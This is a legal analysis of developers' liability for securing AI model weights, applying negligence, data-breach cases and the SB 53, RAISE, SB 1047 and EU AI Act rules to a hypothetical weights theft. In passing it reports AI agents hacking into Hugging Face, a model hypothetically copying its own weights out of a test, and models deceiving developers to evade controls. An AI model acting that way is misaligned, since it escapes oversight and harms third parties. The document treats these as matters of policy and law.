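In *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) found the tugs unseaworthy for lacking adequate radios, although most of their competitors were no better equipped. Only one towing company supplied radios to its tugs, and the others relied on sets that crew members happened to own. In the passage reprinted in Whitney's *Economics 319* course materials, Hand noted that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"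 in adopting new devices. Later decisions listed under the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) cite the case in other settings, including a train derailment and a shipment of temperature-sensitive cargo.

A frontier developer at RAND's SL3 could therefore cite its competitors' practices as evidence that it was careful, but a court could still decide that the whole industry was careless. That is most likely for controls that, like the radio, are cheap, reliable and already in use somewhere, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights. It is less likely for the isolated buildings in the draft SL5 standard, which are expensive and take years to prepare.

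Developers' methods of containing their own models may have lagged. METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, as CyberScoop reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). If a model copied its own weights out of such a test, the developer could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors used the same methods. It also could not escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, because a California law signed in 2025 bars that defense, as Lotz notes.

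Courts still give common practice some weight. In United States v. Carroll Towing, Judge Learned Hand left open whether a barge's attendant had to stay aboard at night, because the harbour's custom might not have required it and might properly have decided the question. A court without technical knowledge will be tempted to follow industry practice on difficult questions, such as how much defence against a state attacker is enough.

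### Fair notice under a vague duty

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the government from punishing people under a rule so unclear that they could not have known it covered their conduct. A developer facing a penalty for security that was not "reasonable" or "appropriate" would probably raise this "fair notice" defence, as the hotel company Wyndham did in the best-known American data security case.

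Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. They took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. The FTC sued under a statute that bans "unfair" practices and doesn't mention computers. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told companies how much security the statute required.

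The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this defence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). The court held that Wyndham wasn't entitled to know exactly which practices the FTC considered necessary, only to be able to foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful under the statute. Under that statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The judges read this as a comparison of the probability and size of the harm with the cost of stronger security, which is very close to Hand's test.

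The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline but held that due process doesn't guarantee a law without close calls. They thought Wyndham's case wasn't close, particularly after the second break-in. Wyndham had argued that the FTC's theory would let the agency sue a supermarket for being sloppy about banana peels. The court replied that a supermarket whose peels tripped 619,000 customers would hardly deserve immunity. Because the ruling came before trial, it assumed that the FTC's allegations were true. The two sides settled later that year.

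Under this reasoning, a developer that kept its weights unencrypted behind a shared password would have no fair notice defence to a duty of reasonable protection. A developer at SL3 that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service would be a borderline case, of the kind the court accepted as a normal result of open wording.

AI developers could argue, as Wyndham could not, that no regulator has an established record on the security they must provide. Before the hotel break-ins, the FTC had published a security guide for businesses and brought complaints against other companies for similar failures, and the court relied on both. No regulator has a comparable record on model weights, so a state would have to point to other warnings, such as RAND's 2024 report and the developers' own promises to the White House in 2023. But courts tolerate vaguer language in civil rules for businesses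 than in criminal law, and SB 53 carries civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

The fair notice argument has already reached the courts in a challenge to another Californian AI law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes constitutional claims about trade secrets and compelled speech. xAI also argued that AB 2013 was too vague, and the state replied that the law gives "sufficient guidance about what must be disclosed", according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

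Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a federal district court denied xAI an injunction against AB 2013, and that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm. The denial is not a final ruling on the law's validity. If the courts uphold AB 2013, a vagueness challenge to SB 53's security clause would probably fail too, because that clause also requires a company to describe its own practices.

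### What a court can order

A vague duty can support a lawsuit but may not support a court order. LabMD, a small Georgia company that tested samples for cancer, came to the FTC's attention after a billing manager installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 people. A security firm found the file, failed to sell LabMD its services, and passed the file to the FTC. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

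In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, but threw out the FTC's order because it did not specify what the company had to do or stop doing. Orders must be specific because a company that disobeys one can face severe sanctions. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the court reasoned, the agency's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs a certain control, LabMD's expert would disagree, and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them.

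The decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the problem it identifies can arise in any court. According to Lotz, LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI from "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices". A judge would have trouble enforcing that for the same reason. The group also wants OpenAI to stop knowingly accessing computers without authorization, and an order to do so would be much easier to enforce because it specifies an act.

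An attorney general who won a case about badly protected weights would face the same difficulty, because an order to "protect the weights reasonably" would be open to LabMD's objection. The state would have to ask for specific controls or a specific test, such as a requirement that ten professional testers, working for three months, fail to copy the weights. The FTC adapted in this way from 2019, when its data security orders began to list particular safeguards and require stronger outside assessments.

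### "Adequate" protection in the EU

No court has interpreted the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act. The closest guide is a ruling on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures "appropriate" to the risk.

In 2019 the press reported that hackers had broken into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and data on more than 6 million people appeared online. A woman identified as VB claimed 1,000 lev, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's highest administrative court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

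In case C-340/21, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage the risk of breaches, not to eliminate it. But the organisation that holds the data must prove that its measures were appropriate, because the GDPR makes it responsible for demonstrating compliance. It also can't avoid paying compensation merely because hackers caused the harm, and must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

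The ruling also requires judges to identify the risks and their possible consequences, then check whether the content of the security measures and the way the organisation applied them fit those risks. Checking that a policy exists isn't enough. An expert's report is neither always necessary nor always sufficient.

The ruling would help a provider whose weights had been stolen, because Article 55 requires an "adequate level" of protection, not perfect protection. A signatory to the Code of Practice might argue in its defence that it met its own Security Goal, but the ruling would weaken that argument, because a court that examined the substance of its security could still find the goal too low for the model's risks.

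The burden of proof may differ under Article 55 of the AI Act. The GDPR ruling concerned a claim for compensation, while the most likely case under Article 55 is a company's challenge to a Commission fine. The Act allows such fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and the Commission would normally have to prove the breach. A provider that hasn't signed the Code would be in a weaker position, since it has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

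Unlike Article 55, the GDPR also requires organisations to consider the state of the art and the cost of implementing security measures. The negligence requirement would still help a provider, because omitting a defence that nobody could have built is hardly negligent.

### A company's own promises

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a developer to follow its own framework, so disputes will often depend on the exact wording of a promise. The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center won a case over wording. In 2012 and 2013, the hospital lost three unencrypted devices (a stolen laptop and two USB drives) that held health data on about 35,000 people. The US Department of Health and Human Services imposed a penalty of about $4.3 million.

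The federal rule on medical data required M.D. Anderson, a hospital, to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt the data. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2021 that it had done so by adopting an encryption policy, giving staff encryption tools and training them. In the court's view, the loss of three unencrypted devices showed only that some people had ignored the mechanism. The court said the rule did not require "bulletproof" protection, and that the government could have written a stricter rule. It also faulted the Department of Health and Human Services for penalising M.D. Anderson when it had not penalised other organisations for similar losses.

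Under the same reading, the wording of a framework would matter a great deal. A developer that promises to maintain "a system for encrypting model weights" might not breach that promise by forgetting to encrypt one copy, but a developer that promises that "all model weights are encrypted at rest" would be in breach as soon as someone made an unencrypted copy. OpenAI's framework lists encryption of the weights in storage and in transit as one of its measures. A court would have to decide whether that describes a general practice or a guarantee for every copy.

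A developer's framework can also be ambiguous, and it isn't settled who should bear the consequences. Under contract law, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would be the developer. Under laws that impose penalties, they often interpret it in favor of the defendant, which would also be the developer. OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous when a watchdog accused it of violating SB 53, so this question may reach a judge soon.

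The case against SolarWinds, a software company, is the best guide to claims that a company misdescribed its security. Hackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to the company's Orion software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that they had misled investors, in part through a "Security Statement" on the company's website.

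In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case. He threw out the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because their general praise of the company's security was too vague for investors to rely on. He found the company's warnings to investors about hacking adequate, and he rejected the claims about its first reports of the attack because he thought those claims depended on hindsight. He also rejected the SEC's argument that the term "internal accounting controls" in the securities laws covers cybersecurity controls.

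The court let the claim about the Security Statement proceed. In that statement, SolarWinds said it limited employees' access to what their jobs required and enforced strong passwords. According to the SEC, company records showed that many employees had administrator rights and that some passwords were as weak as "solarwinds123". SolarWinds had made definite statements about existing practices, so the SEC could compare them with what the company actually did.

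The case never reached trial. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case, including the surviving claim, and can't bring it again. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Engelmayer's ruling remains the most detailed judicial treatment of a company's public security statements, but no appeals court reviewed it.

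The California Attorney General's suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming robust monitoring and secure test environments. Under Engelmayer's approach, a court may dismiss a word like "robust" as promotion, but evidence can contradict a claim that the company tested its models in isolated environments. Vaguer statements may be enough under California's consumer law, though, because it is broader than federal securities law.

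A framework under SB 53 exposes a developer to more legal risk than SolarWinds's Security Statement did. The SEC had to show that the statement misled investors and, for its fraud claims, that SolarWinds knew this or was reckless about it. The attorney general only has to show that the developer didn't follow its framework, even if the framework was accurate when the developer published it.

### Where stolen personal data is a poor guide

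Personal data breaches are common. Many companies have to report them and insurers pay claims on them, so an expert can estimate how often hackers steal data from hotels with weak passwords. Too few thefts of leading models are known to make such an estimate, so a court that applied Hand's test to model weights would have to rely largely on experts' guesses about P.

Harm from stolen weights is also harder to trace than harm from stolen card numbers. When hackers steal card numbers, a bank can add up the fraudulent charges and name the customers affected. A thief who steals weights may wait two years, remove the model's refusals and use it in an attack on people who had never heard of the developer. The plaintiff would have to prove that the stolen model contributed to the attack, probably without the thief's cooperation.

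Deleting data is often the cheapest way to protect it. A hotel doesn't need to keep every guest's card number, so a court can reasonably ask why one did. A developer can keep fewer copies of its model's weights, but it can't delete them all while it still sells the model.

State attackers cause the greatest difficulty. The attackers at Wyndham were criminals, nobody showed that thieves had targeted M.D. Anderson for its data, and LabMD's file leaked through an employee's mistake. The SolarWinds case involved a state, but the judge examined only what the company had told investors, so he didn't have to decide whether a private company should have been able to stop Russian intelligence.

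The breach at the credit bureau Equifax shows that a state attacker doesn't automatically excuse the victim. In 2017, hackers stole data on about 147 million Americans through a flaw in web software for which a fix had been available for two months. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million in a settlement with federal and state authorities. The next year, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. The settlement was not a court ruling, but a judge probably would not have excused the unpatched flaw because of who exploited it, since the fix was inexpensive and would have stopped unskilled attackers as well as a military.

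An intelligence service that wants a frontier model may use a flaw nobody else knows about, or recruit an engineer. The personal data cases give almost no guidance on whether a company should have withstood that. Under negligence law, a developer can't call the attack a surprise, because states are among the most foreseeable thieves of a leading model. But the more capable the service, the less any single precaution would have helped, which weighs in the developer's favor.

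Evidence would be another obstacle, because much of what governments know about foreign intelligence services is secret. The developer's expert might testify that the attack was unstoppable, with no independent witness to contradict him. The lack of evidence would hurt the developer in a GDPR-style case, where the company bears the burden of proof, but would hurt the plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case.

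Judges would probably look at how the thief got in and avoid deciding which states' attacks a developer must be able to stop. A developer whose weights were stolen through an old software flaw or a shared password would probably lose in court, even if the thief was a foreign intelligence officer. A developer with sound controls would have a good chance of winning if the thief used a previously unknown flaw.

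## One theft of model weights judged under each law

Suppose a developer has yearly revenue of 2 billion dollars or euros. It says in its published framework that it defends its model weights against criminal groups but not against the strongest state services. A foreign intelligence service recruits one of the company's contractors and obtains the weights of an unreleased model. Nobody dies or is injured, and the company discovers the theft a few weeks later.

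Applying some of the laws requires a few more invented facts. The company spent $400 million on computing to train the stolen model. It does part of its development in New York, which matters because both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in that state. It sells older models in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. The theft happens in 2027, and SB 1047 and the first RAISE text apply as if they were in force.

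| Law | Must the company report this theft? | Deadline | Ceiling, first violation | Ceiling, later violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if it raised the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $40 million (2% of revenue) | $120 million (6%) |
| SB 53 | No | None | $1 million (0.05%) | $1 million (0.05%) |
| RAISE Act, first text | Yes, if it raised the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $10 million (0.5%) | $30 million (1.5%) |
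| RAISE Act, final text | No | None | $1 million (0.05%) | $3 million (0.15%) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, under the Code | 5 days | €60 million (3%) | €60 million (3%) |

### SB 1047

The theft alone would not have proved a violation. The company's weak point would have been its decision to leave out the strongest state intelligence services, since the clause mentioned advanced persistent threats. Even if a court accepted that no company can reliably stop such a service, the case would probably have depended on how well the company limited what any one contractor could copy, because a careful company sets such limits no matter who might recruit him.

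The attorney general would have had plenty of evidence, because he could have requested the unredacted protocol and audit report even for an unreleased model. But there might have been no signed statement of compliance for this model, because a developer did not have to submit one until 30 days after first using a model for something other than training or evaluation.

In the text that AGORA reprints, the theft of weights is a safety incident if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". The company would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of the theft, or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. If the company's own tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, an unmonitored copy in the hands of a foreign intelligence service clearly increased the risk of critical harm. If the model had no dangerous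 abilities, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, which is $40 million here, and 30% for a later violation. A court could impose it only if the violation caused one of several listed harms or an imminent threat to public safety. The list includes "theft or misappropriation of property", and model weights are arguably property. The company would have argued that the list protects other people, not a developer that loses its own files, and the bill does not settle the point.

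Failing to report the theft would have been a separate violation. But a late report seldom causes one of the harms the law lists, so the attorney general might have won only a court order for that violation.

### SB 53

The company probably did not violate State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) if it followed its framework, since the law does not prevent a developer from openly declining to defend against the strongest state intelligence services. But if the company wrote in its framework that it checks every contractor's background and it never checked this one, it broke the law before the theft.

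The attorney general might also argue that the company's framework is incomplete. It has to cover transfers by "internal or external parties", and a framework that describes only defences against outside hackers arguably doesn't, no matter who recruited the contractor. The company's records would show whether it kept its promises, if he could get them.

SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft, because nobody was hurt. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft doesn't become a critical safety incident until someone has died or been injured, so neither deadline applies. Even if the company learned that the thieves were about to use its model in an attack, SB 53 would not require it to warn anyone.

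The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the company's revenue, but the law has no rule for counting violations. If the company skipped 40 background checks, the attorney general could claim 40 violations and seek up to $40 million, while the company would argue that it committed only one. The attorney general could also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, under which he is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant in the OpenAI case, according to Xinhua.

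### The first RAISE text

The company had not released the stolen model, but if its engineers were already using the model for everyday programming, that counted as deployment and the company needed a protocol for it. If they were only testing it, the attorney general would have had to rely on the protocol for an older model. The New York State Senate text required a protocol to protect "frontier models within the large developer's control", which arguably includes a model still in testing.

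She could then have argued that a protocol excluding the strongest state services did not "appropriately reduce the risk" from sophisticated actors. The company's best answer would have been that its defences against criminals also make theft harder for a state. The protocol would have been the main evidence.

The company would have had 72 hours to report the theft to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services if the theft provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". As under SB 1047, whether it did would have depended on what the model could do.

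The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Unlike SB 1047, this text didn't require the violation to cause harm, so failing to report could have cost $10 million by itself. If a court had treated an inadequate protocol as the first violation and the missing report as a later one, the total could have reached $40 million.

### The final RAISE Act

As in California, the company complies if it follows its framework, but the framework has to be more detailed. It would be too thin if it covered little more than which attackers the company defends against, because it would leave out how the company defends against them. A framework that explained the company's controls on contractors would pass, even with the exclusion for strong state services. The evidence would be the same as under SB 53.

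The New York State Senate text uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which excludes this theft, so the company does not have to report it. New York's 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days, therefore does not apply.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services might be able to use its power over reporting to make developers report every theft of frontier weights. The company could object that the legislature deliberately limited reports to thefts that cause injury.

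The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

### Article 55

The company would first argue that the AI Act does not apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the company had not sold this one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, and recital 115 calls for protection throughout the lifecycle where appropriate. The company also accepted that principle when it signed the *Code of Practice*. Still, the Commission can fine the company only for breaching the Act, so the objection could succeed if the company never brings the model to the EU.

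If the Act applies, the company is in a weaker position than in California. Its Security Goal had to cover insider threats, and the Code does not exempt insiders working for a state. Excluding the strongest state services from the goal may therefore not excuse the company for failing to stop a contractor. The company could answer that a contractor backed by an intelligence service is a much stronger opponent than a disgruntled employee. As in the GDPR cases, the theft alone would not prove that the company's protection was inadequate.

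The AI Office would not yet have a Model Report for the stolen model, because the report is due when a model goes on the market. It would have the company's framework and its reports on older models. Those reports must describe in general terms how the company's next models may differ and what new security measures it plans for them, so the AI Office could check whether the company had prepared to protect a more valuable model.

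A signatory to the Code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights by "an unauthorised actor". The company would have to explain how the theft happened and how it was responding, then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A company that had not signed the Code would have more room to argue that the theft was not a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property, and copying a file fits that list poorly. Even a signatory might try this argument, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, but the argument would contradict the Code's explicit deadline for reporting this kind of theft.

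The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum is €60 million.

### The reporting gap

In this case, a foreign service has a full copy of an unreleased frontier model, and the company doesn't have to tell either California or New York under the laws now on their books. (A listed company would usually have to tell its investors about a material cybersecurity incident, but many developers are private.)

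California and New York require the company to report the theft only if it leads to an injury, which may happen years later. If the thieves used the model in an attack in 2030 and someone was hurt, the company would have to report the theft only once it discovered the connection, which it might never do. Officials could do much more if they learned of the theft in 2027, when they could warn likely targets, look for the contractor's contacts and ask other developers whether the same service had approached their staff.

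The condition was a late addition to SB 53, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Some condition is arguably reasonable, since "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opened a file after her permission had expired, and the state has little use for hundreds of such reports. But a condition based on risk would exclude them too, and SB 53 already uses one for another kind of incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer must report this when it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody is hurt. The same wording would have covered the theft of a dangerous model.

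SB 53's whistleblower section has a broader definition, which also covers a theft of weights that causes property damage or loss. That definition only helps determine which employees are protected, so it doesn't require the company to report anything. Protected employees could tell the attorney general about the theft even without a violation, if they reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

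A similar gap appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill listed a model acting on its own among its safety incidents, so it would probably have required a report if the attack had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

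There is now broad support for changing SB 53. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, a state report recommended that California expand incident reporting and set baseline standards for AI companies (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). An expansion would cover this theft only if it dropped the injury condition for stolen weights or replaced it with one based on risk.

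### Changing one fact at a time

Two changes to the case affect whether the company broke its duty. In the first, the framework promised to stop state services. In the second, the framework is unchanged, but a criminal working alone recruited the contractor.

| Law | Original case | Framework promised to stop state services | Thief was a lone criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Depends on the controls on contractors | Probably broken | Probably broken |
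| SB 53 | Not broken if the company followed its framework | Broken, if the promise was a guarantee | Broken, if the promise was a guarantee |
| RAISE Act, first text | Arguable | Probably broken | Probably broken |
| RAISE Act, final text | Not broken if the company followed a detailed framework | Broken, if the promise was a guarantee | Broken, if the promise was a guarantee |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Arguable | Probably broken | Probably broken |

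The promise to stop state services matters most under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act. There, it turns a lawful failure into a violation, even though the company's security and the theft are unchanged. As with promises about encryption, the theft breaks a guarantee that state services will fail to steal the weights, but not necessarily a statement that the company maintains controls designed to resist them. The same promise would have hurt the company under SB 1047, which required it to carry out its protocol as written. In the EU, the theft would be much harder to explain if the company's Security Goal included state services.

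If the thief was a lone criminal, the company cannot rely on its exclusion of strong state services, because it said it could defend against criminal groups, and one criminal is normally weaker than a group. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, a court would ask why protections meant to account for sophisticated attackers failed against an unsophisticated one. Every signatory to the Code also has to plan for outsiders stronger than a lone criminal, so the company would have little defence. The theft would still not prove a breach, because a good system can fail once against a lucky attacker.

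Neither change affects the current reporting duties in California and New York, because nobody is hurt in either version. The company could break its promise to stop theft by state intelligence services, become liable for a penalty in both states, and have no duty to report the theft. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, the company would still have had to consider whether the theft raised the risk of critical harm. The answer might differ for a lone criminal, who may lack the computers to run the model but could sell the weights or post them online. The EU's five-day deadline and all the penalty ceilings stay the same, because none of them depends on who the thief was.
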